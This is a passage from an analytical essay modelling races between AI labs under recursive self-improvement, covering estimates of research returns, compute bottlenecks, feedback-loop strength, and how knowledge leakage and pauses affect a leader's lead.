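$$\frac{S_L}{S_F} \to \left(\frac{C_L}{C_F}\right)^{\lambda/(\beta-\lambda)} = \left(\frac{C_L}{C_F}\right)^{r/(1-r)}.$$

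A head start does not affect this limit, but an advantage in compute does. If the leader has twice the compute, its software ends up twice as good when $r$ is 0.5, five times as good when $r$ is 0.7 and 512 times as good when $r$ is 0.9. So a modest advantage in compute can sustain a large permanent gap even where a head start fades.

The ratio approaches its limit slowly. With $\lambda$ at 1, $r$ at 0.7 and a follower whose software initially doubles every two months, the ratio is 3.0 after ten months, 3.8 after two years and 4.5 after five years.

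The result also depends on whether compute is used for experiments as well as for running AI labour. In Davidson and Houlden's version of the equation, compute for experiments counts as much as AI labour, so doubling a lab's compute increases both inputs, and the exponent in the limit becomes $2r/(1-r)$. At $r = 0.7$, twice the compute would give about 25 times the software instead of five.

When $r = 1$, each lab's software grows exponentially at its own rate, so the ratio between them also grows exponentially, without limit. If the follower's software doubles every two months and the leader's every month, the ratio doubles every two months.

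### A follower with more chips

A lab that starts late can catch up if it has more compute. If it is $c$ times as fast as the leader at the same software level and starts $\tau$ months late, it draws level $\tau/(c-1)$ months after its own start. A lab that is 10% faster and starts two months late therefore takes 20 months. This time does not depend on $r$, because both labs follow the same path and differ only in speed.

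Gan uses a similar argument to find how much a leader can slow down without being overtaken. At the moment of overtaking, both labs have the same capability, so AI makes their research equally productive. The leader therefore stays ahead if its research capacity at that point would at least match the follower's. Leakage does not affect this condition, since a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The leader could therefore cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to about 0.9% and still stay ahead. If it cut the share to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

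When $r$ is above 1, a follower with more compute may not have enough time to catch up. With the values from the first table ($\lambda = 1$, $r = 1.2$ and a two-month lead), a follower with 10% more compute would need 20 months to catch up, but the leader's formula reaches infinity after 15.3 months on the follower's clock, 13 days before the follower's does. With 15% more compute, the follower overtakes in month 13 and its formula reaches infinity eight days before the leader's. The follower needs about 13% more compute to overtake the leader before the leader's formula reaches infinity.

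At $r = 0.7$, this difference matters much less. A follower with 10% more compute overtakes after 20 months and eventually has software 25% better than its rival's. One with 15% more overtakes sooner and ends up 39% better. When $r$ is above 1, a few percentage points of compute or a week or two in the starting date can decide which lab accelerates away first. The infinities are artefacts, but the outcome of a real race would presumably become very sensitive to small differences well before that point.

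Forethought adds that, for countries, the outcome depends on whether competitors are counted separately or as a bloc. In Davidson's example, the United States produces 25% of world output and tries to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. If the other countries trade freely with one another, they form a bloc three times its size, which outgrows the United States when growth is accelerating. Several trailing labs could similarly outgrow the leader if they agreed to pool their chips and results despite being rivals.

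Li and colleagues also account for luck by replacing smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as software gets better. This turns the single date at which the formula reaches infinity into a range of dates. With Chan and colleagues' values and improvements of 10% each, Li and colleagues' formulas give an average time to infinity of 17 months, with a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If two identical labs start two months apart and their luck is independent, the later one has about a 27% chance of reaching infinity first. That chance rises to about 40% if each improvement doubles the software level.

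Li and colleagues also show that uncertainty about the finish date stays proportional to the time remaining, so a two-month lead becomes harder to overturn as the end approaches. With improvements of 10% each, the follower's chance of finishing first falls to about 7% once the leader expects to need six more months and the follower eight.

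## How large are the returns to AI software research?

No lab has yet handed all its research to AI, so nobody can directly observe $r$ under full automation. Researchers estimate it from the years when people did the work, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. They assume that AI researchers will face the same diminishing returns.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects figures for language models that make a simple example. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. In natural logarithms, efficiency therefore grew by 0.99 a year. OpenAI's staff has grown by 0.85 a year since late 2022, or about 2.3-fold. So

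$$r \approx \frac{0.99}{0.85} \approx 1.2.$$

This figure is rough because the two periods barely overlap and because the shortcut assumes a steady pace of progress. In the one-lab equation, the pace grows at the rate $\lambda g_R - \beta g$, so the ratio underestimates $r$ if progress was speeding up during the period and overestimates it if progress was slowing down.

### Estimates by field

Epoch AI has applied more careful versions of this method to several fields, mostly using counts of researchers or published papers as the research input. Forethought reports some of the results, and Tadepalli reports others.

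| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Interval | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, earlier analysis | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | none given | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | none given | Forethought |
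| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | none given | Forethought |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes 1. The intervals are wide because both growth rates are uncertain. For language models, the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even if OpenAI's staff growth measured research input perfectly, that uncertainty would still put $r$ anywhere between 0.7 and 2.2.

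The estimates also have biases in both directions. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision, and counting staff at one lab misses academic research. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research counted, the true $r$ is higher. Efficiency data also leave out much of what made AI more useful. Forethought argues that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, multiply the gains from better training and could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. New capabilities could plausibly double it again.

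On that basis, Forethought's best guess is that $r$ is now between 1 and 4. The upper end matches a very rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. But all these figures come from decades when researchers' compute was growing. For a lab whose compute stops growing, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, so such a lab's lead over an otherwise identical one could either fade or compound.

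### If experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab had a million times as many researchers but could run no more experiments, most of them might have little to do. How much this slows research depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula,

$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

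where $L$ is AI labour, $C$ is compute for experiments, and $\alpha$ is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research input hits a limit that depends on compute.

At $\sigma = 1$, the formula reduces to the version Davidson and Houlden used, and the feedback depends on $\alpha\lambda/\beta$ instead of $\lambda/\beta$. For a lab that spends its money efficiently, $\alpha$ equals labour's share of research spending. Tadepalli cites an Epoch AI figure of about two thirds for compute's share, which leaves about one third for labour. Multiplying the language-model estimate of 1.89 by one third gives 0.63, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.07, so the only estimate that was clearly above 1 is now probably below it.

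Compute also affects the estimate of $\lambda/\beta$, because labs' compute has grown faster than their staff. Counting both as inputs raises the growth of research input in the opening example from 0.85 to 1.15 a year and lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 0.86.

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the limit is stricter. As AI labour grows without bound,

$$R \to C\,(1-\alpha)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are both one half, and units are chosen so that $L$ and $C$ start at 1, research input can at most double. An invented example applies this limit to two labs with equal, fixed compute. The follower starts two months behind, and software at first doubles every two months. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, $r$ would be 4 without the bottleneck.

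| Leader's software level | Leader's pace relative to its start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.70 |

Even with such high returns, the pace rises by only 14% before harder problems outweigh the extra labour. The follower stays two months behind. The ratio between the labs' software levels rises from 2 to about 2.2, then falls to about 1.7 by the time the leader reaches level 64, roughly a year after the leader began. If both labs kept adding chips at the same steady rate, their pace would settle at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of compute, and the gap would still close. A strong compute bottleneck therefore stops a head start from compounding, whatever the returns to labour.

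The evidence on $\sigma$ is contradictory. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from changes in the relative prices of compute and labour at AI labs. According to Tadepalli, they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would mean that compute is not a bottleneck. When they counted the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, effectively zero. Which figure applies depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

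### Can better experiments remove the limit?

Forethought replies that labs can learn more and more from the same chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, choose more promising experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Labs can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Labs could also shift towards work that needs little training, such as improving prompts and tools.

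This restores acceleration only if the gains continue. Suppose that compute is the only limit and that the information a lab gets from each chip rises in proportion to $S^{\theta}$. Under the one-lab equation, progress then accelerates only if $\theta$ is above $\beta/\lambda$. With Epoch AI's central value of 1.89 for $\lambda/\beta$, $\theta$ must be above 0.53, which means that with every doubling of software, a lab would have to get at least 44% more information from the same chips. One tenfold improvement in how a lab chooses its experiments would speed up research a great deal, but the pace would fall again afterwards.

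Past progress may also have depended on growing compute in a way that better experiments cannot make up for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. By Tadepalli's account of the same research, training efficiency rose an estimated 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold, or 0.09 a year in natural logarithms. If only that remainder continued on fixed compute, the opening calculation would give an $r$ of about 0.1.

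That is probably too pessimistic, because researchers who expect more compute next year have little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with fixed compute might look for such methods, as academic groups already do to some extent. Nobody has yet observed how fast AI researchers would find them.

Early tests of AI agents suggest that returns to extra AI labour can diminish quickly. The evaluation nonprofit METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their performance roughly plateaued after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly. This was one optimisation task, and the curve for agents came from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what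 stronger systems could do.

### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links, without specifying how AI labour and experiments combine. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. If a 1% improvement in software leads to a 0.5% rise in research effort, and a 1% rise in research effort eventually leads to a 1% improvement in software, the loop's strength is 0.5 and each round of gains is half the size of the last.

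Their calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI benchmarks into one scale. Progress accelerates without extra staff or chips if

$$r \times u \times v > 1.$$

Here $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and $v$ is the number of points a lab gains when its software level rises by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The paper puts $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Fitting ECI scores against training compute gives a $v$ of 6.5, if better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equivalent increase in compute. So each additional point must raise research effort by at least about 15%.

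Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little clear evidence that AI was speeding up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. The loop would reach the threshold if the same 16 points made research nearly twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be strengthening.

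The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It is self-reported, Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and it measures individual productivity, which can rise much more than a lab's total research output. An average over 16 points may understate the effect of the newest models. The conclusion is also sensitive to $r$. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, $r$ would be 2.1 and the loop's strength would be 1.18, above the threshold even without a stronger effect from AI. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, $r$ is lower than in the calibration.

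Consider two identical labs that are three months apart, with $\lambda$ at 1 and no new staff or chips. At a strength of 0.56, the ratio between their software levels would fall from 1.30 to 1.20 over a year. With the tenfold estimate, the ratio would start at 1.80 and rise to 2.10. These changes are modest because the loop is close to the threshold in both cases and the calculation leaves out any sudden jump from further automation.

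A feedback loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". Suppose that training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI helps improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. A leader that entered a growth spurt first would pull ahead for a time, but a follower that entered it later could close much of the gap while the process that AI doesn't improve limited the leader's progress.

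### Automating more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli objects to a different assumption of the standard model, that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the lead developer of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all matter. AI progress can increase the share of tasks that AI can perform, which Tadepalli calls capability, or the output per chip on tasks it already performs, which Tadepalli calls efficiency.

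An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster but waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own returns parameter,

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R},$$

and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates. The growth rate of efficiency is $g_\nu$, and $\sigma$ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. The other symbols concern METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It grows at the rate $g_h$, of which software contributes a share $s$. The number $k$ converts longer horizons into a larger share of automated work.

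METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. From METR's timings of people doing tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures give an $r_C$ of 3.45. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four sources, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. On this measure, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and staff at leading labs by 0.86, so $r_E$ is 1.07.

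Drawing every input at random from its plausible range gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for $r_E$ and 0.60 to 8.22 for $r_C$. Both exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this share as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The finding that $r_E$ is lower than $r_C$, which holds in 80% of draws, is more robust. Learning efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

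The model's most serious omission is compute for experiments. Tadepalli's range for research input does extend to a rate that counts this compute, 1.15 a year, and at that rate $r_E$ falls to 0.80. Estimates from the four efficiency sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The high value of $r_C$ depends on an estimate of $k$ from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers $k$ from 1.31 to 0.52, which would reduce $r_C$ to about 1.4.

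The efficiency interval is so wide that it barely constrains how much a small lead would compound. Suppose two identical labs are three months apart, with $\lambda$ at 1, efficiency initially growing at Tadepalli's 0.92 a year, and capability improving fast enough not to hold them back. After a year, the leader's software would be 1.11 times as good as the follower's at the bottom of the interval, 1.28 times at the central value and 1.86 times at the top. If automation first made both labs eight times faster, the ratio would be 1.2 at the bottom and about 57 at the central value. At the top, the formula would reach infinity within three months.

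### How quickly can an advantage multiply?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also allows for the delay before an improvement speeds up research. The model compares two forces through a reproduction number, by analogy with the spread of a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h}.$$

The gain $a$ measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. Only a share $\chi$ of that gain survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The hardening $h$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. When $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and when it is below 1, the effect fades.

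More staff or chips can speed up progress in this model without changing $\mathcal{R}$. The delay limits how fast a lead can compound, as in Li and colleagues' version of the one-lab equation. Burtsev's equations imply that a small capability gap can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ per development cycle, however fast the lab works within each cycle. A lab could relax that limit by shortening the cycle. In Forethought's example, a lab with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could train three times faster and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model.

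Burtsev simulates four strengths of feedback with a half-year delay and compares them with a baseline that would take 24 years to reach human-level AI. In the second weakest case, $\mathcal{R}$ peaks at about 1.06, so a gap between two labs a few months apart could grow by at most about 6% per half-year. The time to human-level AI still falls to 12.9 years, so feedback can bring a capability much closer without rapidly widening the leader's advantage. In the strongest case, $\mathcal{R}$ peaks at about 5.3, and a small gap could grow up to fivefold in one half-year cycle before further progress became too hard to sustain that growth.

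These strengths are all illustrative. Burtsev chose the gain and the hardening to show different outcomes, and says that no direct estimates yet constrain them. The values in a scenario with three secretive labs are illustrative too. In that scenario, the leading lab starts exactly at the threshold, the other two start below it, and little knowledge passes between them. Their capabilities gradually diverge over cycles of about three and a half months. Besides the leader's head start, Burtsev assumes that its AI contributes more to its research than its rivals' AI does to theirs.

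## How much diffusion does it take to stop a leader pulling away?

Accelerating progress widens the capability gap between two labs, while leaks narrow it. To find out which effect is stronger, suppose leaks give the follower a share $\delta$ of the gap each month, on top of what its own research achieves. As before, equations and worked numbers without a named source are original.

The labs are otherwise identical, with equal and fixed compute, so the follower's software grows at the rate

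$$\frac{d\ln S_F}{dt} = g_0 S_F^{\,\varepsilon} + \delta G, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

Because $S_F = S_L e^{-G}$, the follower's own research runs at $g_L e^{-\varepsilon G}$, where $g_L$ is the leader's current pace. Subtracting the follower's growth from the leader's gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g_L\left(1-e^{-\varepsilon G}\right)-\delta G \approx (\varepsilon g_L-\delta)\,G,$$

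where the approximation holds for a small gap. A small gap therefore widens only if $\varepsilon g_L$ is larger than $\delta$. If $r$ is 1 or less, $\varepsilon$ is zero or negative and any leakage at all closes the gap. An $r$ above 1 is necessary for the leader to pull away, but it isn't sufficient.

The product $\varepsilon g_L$ is also the rate at which the leader's pace is growing, so the condition compares two monthly percentages. If 10.6% of the gap leaks each month, the leader's pace must grow by more than 10.6% a month to pull away, doubling at least every six and a half months. Growth in pace that comes from new chips doesn't count if the follower is adding chips at the same rate.

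The 10.6% figure comes from a scenario by Gan, examined below, and nobody has measured it. If $r = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, then $\varepsilon = 1/6$, and at that rate a small gap widens only if software doubles in less than about 1.1 months. The table gives the $r$ the leader needs at other speeds.

| Leader's software doubles every | $r$ needed if $\lambda = 1$ | $r$ needed if $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
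| 6 months | 12.5 | no value is enough |
| 3 months | 1.85 | 4.3 |
| 2 months | 1.44 | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| 2 weeks | 1.08 | 1.15 |

Forethought estimates the recent doubling time for language models at six months. At that speed, leakage of this size would outweigh any plausible returns to research. But progress speeds up when AI takes over the work, and a faster leader can pull away with a smaller $r$. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values (an exponent of 0.3 and an $r$ of 1.2), software would have to double every ten days for the leader to pull away. Their middle estimate of the initial speed-up produces a doubling in 11 days. A leader on that path would start just short of the threshold and might never cross it, because their simulation lowers $r$ after every doubling.

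### Why steady leakage eventually loses

When $r$ stays above 1, the leader's pace keeps rising while $\delta$ is constant, so the leader must eventually cross the threshold. The next table repeats the earlier race with a two-month head start, $r = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, but adds leakage of 10.6% a month.

| Month | Leader's doubling time | Leader's software divided by follower's, no leaks | With leaks |
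|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 months | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 6 | 1.1 months | 3.2 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 19 days | 6.8 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 12 days | 17 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 5 days | 260 | 5.1 |

For six months the follower gains on the leader. Then the leader's doubling time drops below the threshold and the ratio starts to climb, slowly at first. An observer in month ten would find the ratio slightly lower than at the start and might conclude that the lead was stable. Leakage still keeps the lead much smaller, and by month 14 the ratio is 5 instead of the 260 it would be without leakage.

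This result assumes that leaks stay at the same speed while research accelerates. If knowledge instead leaks in proportion to how fast the leader produces it, so that $\delta = m g_L$ for some constant $m$, the leader's pace cancels from the condition and a small gap widens only if $\varepsilon$ is larger than $m$. A leak of 10.6% a month from a leader whose software doubles every two months corresponds to an $m$ of 0.31. That is well above one sixth, so this leader would never pull away. Whether leaks speed up along with research therefore matters more to the long-run outcome than their current size.

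### A follower that does no research

Now consider a follower that lives on leakage alone, behind a leader whose software grows at a constant rate $g$. The gap grows by $g$ a month and shrinks by $\delta G$, so it settles at $G = g/\delta$. The leader covers that distance in

$$\tau = \frac{G}{g} = \frac{1}{\delta}$$

months. At 10.6% a month the follower trails by 9.4 months, whatever the leader's speed. A faster leader gets further ahead in capability but no further ahead in time.

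If the leader's pace grows at a steady rate $a$, the follower's lag settles at $\ln(1+a/\delta)/a$ months, which is shorter than $1/\delta$. If that pace doubles every six months, the pure imitator is 6.4 months behind, but the gap in capability also doubles every six months.

### Does a wide gap make copying easier or harder?

The term $\delta G$ assumes that a follower twice as far behind learns twice as much each month. Economists who study how technology spreads between countries have used other assumptions, and the choice matters a lot once the gap is wide.

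The standard starting point is Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain why educated people, such as better-educated American farmers, adopt new techniques sooner. In their simplest model, technology in practice follows the frontier after a fixed delay that education shortens. This delay is the same as the constant lead time $\tau$. They found this model unsatisfactory because firms should hurry more when the techniques they haven't adopted are more profitable. They preferred a version in which technology in practice improves in proportion to its distance below the best available knowledge. It eventually grows as fast as the frontier, at a fixed ratio below it, and when that ratio is close to 1 the delay is again about $1/\delta$.

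Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, added a logistic alternative, in which a follower that is far behind has trouble using what it sees. They also gave a general formula that contains both versions as special cases. The linear form used above lies midway between them. In terms of the ratio $q = S_L/S_F$, the follower's monthly growth from copying is:

| Form of catch-up | Growth from copying | At $q = 1.1$, $\delta$ = 10.6% | At $q = 8$ |
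|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson–Phelps | $\delta(q-1)$ | 1.1% | 74% |
| Linear in $G$ | $\delta\ln q$ | 1.0% | 22% |
| Logistic | $\delta(1-1/q)$ | 1.0% | 9% |

When the labs are close, the three forms are practically the same, so the threshold for a small gap holds under all of them. When the gap is large, a Nelson–Phelps follower moves quickly back towards the leader, while a logistic follower can never gain more than $\delta$ a month from copying.

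If the leader's own research is faster than the follower's by a constant amount, perhaps because the leader has more chips, the lead, measured as a ratio, settles at the level where the follower's copying makes up the difference in speed.

| Leader's growth advantage divided by $\delta$ | Nelson–Phelps | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.3 | grows without limit |

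When the leader's advantage is half the catch-up coefficient, the forms differ only in how far behind the follower ends up. When the advantage is 1.2 times the coefficient, the follower in the logistic form keeps falling further behind, even when it copies as fast as it can.

In the earlier example of unequal compute, the leader's software doubles every month, while the follower's own work doubles its software every two months. With $\delta$ at 10.6%, the leader's growth-rate advantage is 3.3 times $\delta$. Without leaks, the ratio of the leader's software level to the follower's doubled every two months. With leaks, the ratio levels off at 4.3 under Nelson–Phelps and at 26 under the linear form, but under the logistic form it eventually doubles about every three months. The choice of formula matters more here than any reasonable adjustment to $\delta$.

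Evidence from countries favours the logistic form. In a 2002 draft of the chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel fitted the general formula to the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, using average years of schooling to measure a country's ability to absorb technology. They estimated that a country needed 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to grow at least as fast as the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. They call this reassuring but not a formal test, because they estimated the threshold from the same data.

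Schooling in 1960 is a distant comparison for AI labs in 2026. A lab can hire people who already understand the frontier, which a country with few schools can't do on any scale. But one reason Benhabib and Spiegel give for slow catch-up does seem to carry over. Citing Basu and Weil, they note that a leader's technology may not be "appropriate" for a follower with a different mix of capital and labour. Similarly, a training method that helps only on a very large cluster would be of little use to a lab with a tenth of the chips, even if the lab had all the details. If many of the leader's discoveries are like that, catch-up may be closer to logistic.

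All of these forms also treat leakage as a smooth flow, but a theft of the leader's best model might close much of the gap in one night and then contribute nothing for a year.

### Gan's leader and follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan builds a two-country model that combines own research with leakage, in order to study whether rivals could sustain an agreement to pause AI development. Capability is an index $X$ that runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. With the calibrated functions filled in, the leader's law is

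$$\frac{dX_L}{dt} = \theta\,10^{X_L}\sqrt{xK}.$$

As before, the leader's compute $K$ doubles every six months, and a share $x$ of it, normally half, goes to capability research. The constant $\theta$ is set so that $X_L$ takes 18 months to climb from 0 to 1 at full speed. Because of the factor $10^{X_L}$, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the climb as at the beginning.

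The follower has research of its own and also receives leaked knowledge:

$$\frac{dX_F}{dt} = a_F\,2^{t/12}\,10^{X_F} + \delta\,\max(X_L-X_F,\,0).$$

Its research capacity doubles every year, as the leader's does. The last term is zero if the follower gets ahead.

When compute is fixed, the leader's law is the one-lab equation in different units, with $X$ in place of $\ln S$ and a positive $\varepsilon$. Gan's scenario therefore assumes returns high enough for progress to accelerate. The match between the equations also makes it reasonable to use his $\delta$ for a gap in log software, though he doesn't make that comparison.

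The calibration has $a_F$ at 0.0016 and $\delta$ at 0.106 a month. The follower starts at −0.0585 on the index, where the leader stood six months earlier. At month zero, then:

- The leader moves 0.0123 a month.
- The follower moves 0.0014 a month by its own research.
- Diffusion adds $0.106 \times 0.0585 = 0.0062$ a month.

The follower's total speed is 0.0076, of which 81% comes from diffusion. Gan chose the parameters so that this exactly equals the leader's speed six months earlier. The follower therefore stays six months behind, while the gap between the two widens by 8% a month.

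Running both equations forward at full speed gives the rest of the race.

| Month | Leader's index | Follower's index | Gap | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.098 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.106 | 0.188 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.196 | 0.297 | 5.4 months |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 0.645 | 4.9 months |

The leader's advantage in capability grows elevenfold, even though its lead in time shrinks by more than a month. When the leader surpasses human scientists everywhere, the follower has reached the capability the leader had in month 13, about a third of the way up the index.

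This is partly because the follower's own research is weaker. If the follower were as good at research as the leader, the threshold from the start of this section would apply. With leakage of 10.6% a month, a small gap would then shrink until the leader's speed reached 0.046 a month, shortly before month 12 and about two thirds of the way through the climb, and would widen after that.

### If the leader stops

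Gan also asks how long a halted leader stays ahead. Let the follower's own research run at a constant speed $a$, and let the gap be $G_0$ on the capability index when the leader stops. The gap then shrinks at the rate $a+\delta G$, and solving for the moment it reaches zero gives a catch-up time of

$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}.$$

Here $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. With the month-zero numbers, $u$ is 4.4 and the follower needs about 16 months to catch up. It closes the first half of the gap in five months and the rest in 11 more, because leakage slows as there is less left to learn. Gan's full model gives a shorter time, 12 months, because growing compute and rising capability speed up the follower's own research during the catch-up.

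A lead built on leaks therefore lasts longer than it appears to. This advantage shrinks if both sides pause, because compute keeps growing while capability stays the same. A follower that secretly resumes work would catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause, or 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

If the leader slows to a steady speed $\nu$ instead of halting, the gap moves towards

$$G^* = \frac{\nu-a}{\delta}.$$

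If $\nu$ is less than $a$, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, whatever the leak rate $\delta$. If $\nu$ is greater than $a$, $\delta$ determines the size of the remaining lead. Substituting $G^*$ into the catch-up formula gives a catch-up time of $\ln(\nu/a)/\delta$, so a leader that settles at twice the speed of the follower's own research could stop for only six and a half months before losing its lead.

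The timing of the slowdown also matters. In Gan's simulation of a full-speed race, the follower's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months. Capping the leader's monthly risk of catastrophe lets it run freely early on but slows it near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and catch-up time falls to 1.5 months. Spreading the delay over the whole period, by fixing the research share at 5%, keeps catch-up time at 4.5 months or more. The late slowdown also raises Gan's estimate of the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower, whose safety research is weaker, is then working at high capability too. Both estimates assume a 75% risk from the leader's full-speed development alone.

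### Where the 81% comes from

Gan estimates that trailing developers get 81% of their progress from the leader, a figure he describes as "model-implied rather than directly measured". He took two judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the follower is four to eight months behind, and it would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. He then solved for the mix of research and leakage that fits both judgements.

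The logic runs through the ratio of catch-up time to lead time. For a follower that was keeping pace before the halt, this ratio is

$$\frac{T^*}{\tau} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}.$$

Without leaks, $u$ is zero and the ratio is 1. So if a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch up, leakage must be heavy. Gan reports the diffusion share for three possible lead times, and the formula also gives the leak rate.

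| Lead time | Catch-up time | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Implied $\delta$ per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% | 24% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% | 13% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 58% | 7% |

These figures use a constant research speed, so the middle row differs a little from the full calibration. The leads all come from the same scenario, yet the leak rate more than triples from one end of the range to the other. With $r$ at 1.2 and $\lambda$ at 1, a leader facing the lowest rate would start to pull away once its software doubled every seven weeks, but at the highest rate its software would have to double every two weeks.

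The catch-up target is the weaker of the two inputs. Outsiders can at least try to estimate a lead time by comparing public models, but no leading lab has stopped for long enough to show how long catching up would take. Gan also varied the mix while keeping the six-month lag and the follower's starting speed fixed. As diffusion's share falls from 81% to 41%, catch-up time drops from 12 months to 7.6, and with no diffusion it is 6. So a leader considering a pause can't tell from its lead time alone whether it has six months or a year.

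### Which lever widens the lead?

A government that wants more room for its leading developers could restrict the follower's chips, which slows the follower's own research, or tighten security, which reduces $\delta$. Gan works out how each affects catch-up time:

$$\frac{\partial T^*}{\partial\ln a} = -\tau, \qquad \frac{\partial T^*}{\partial\ln\delta} = -(T^*-\tau).$$

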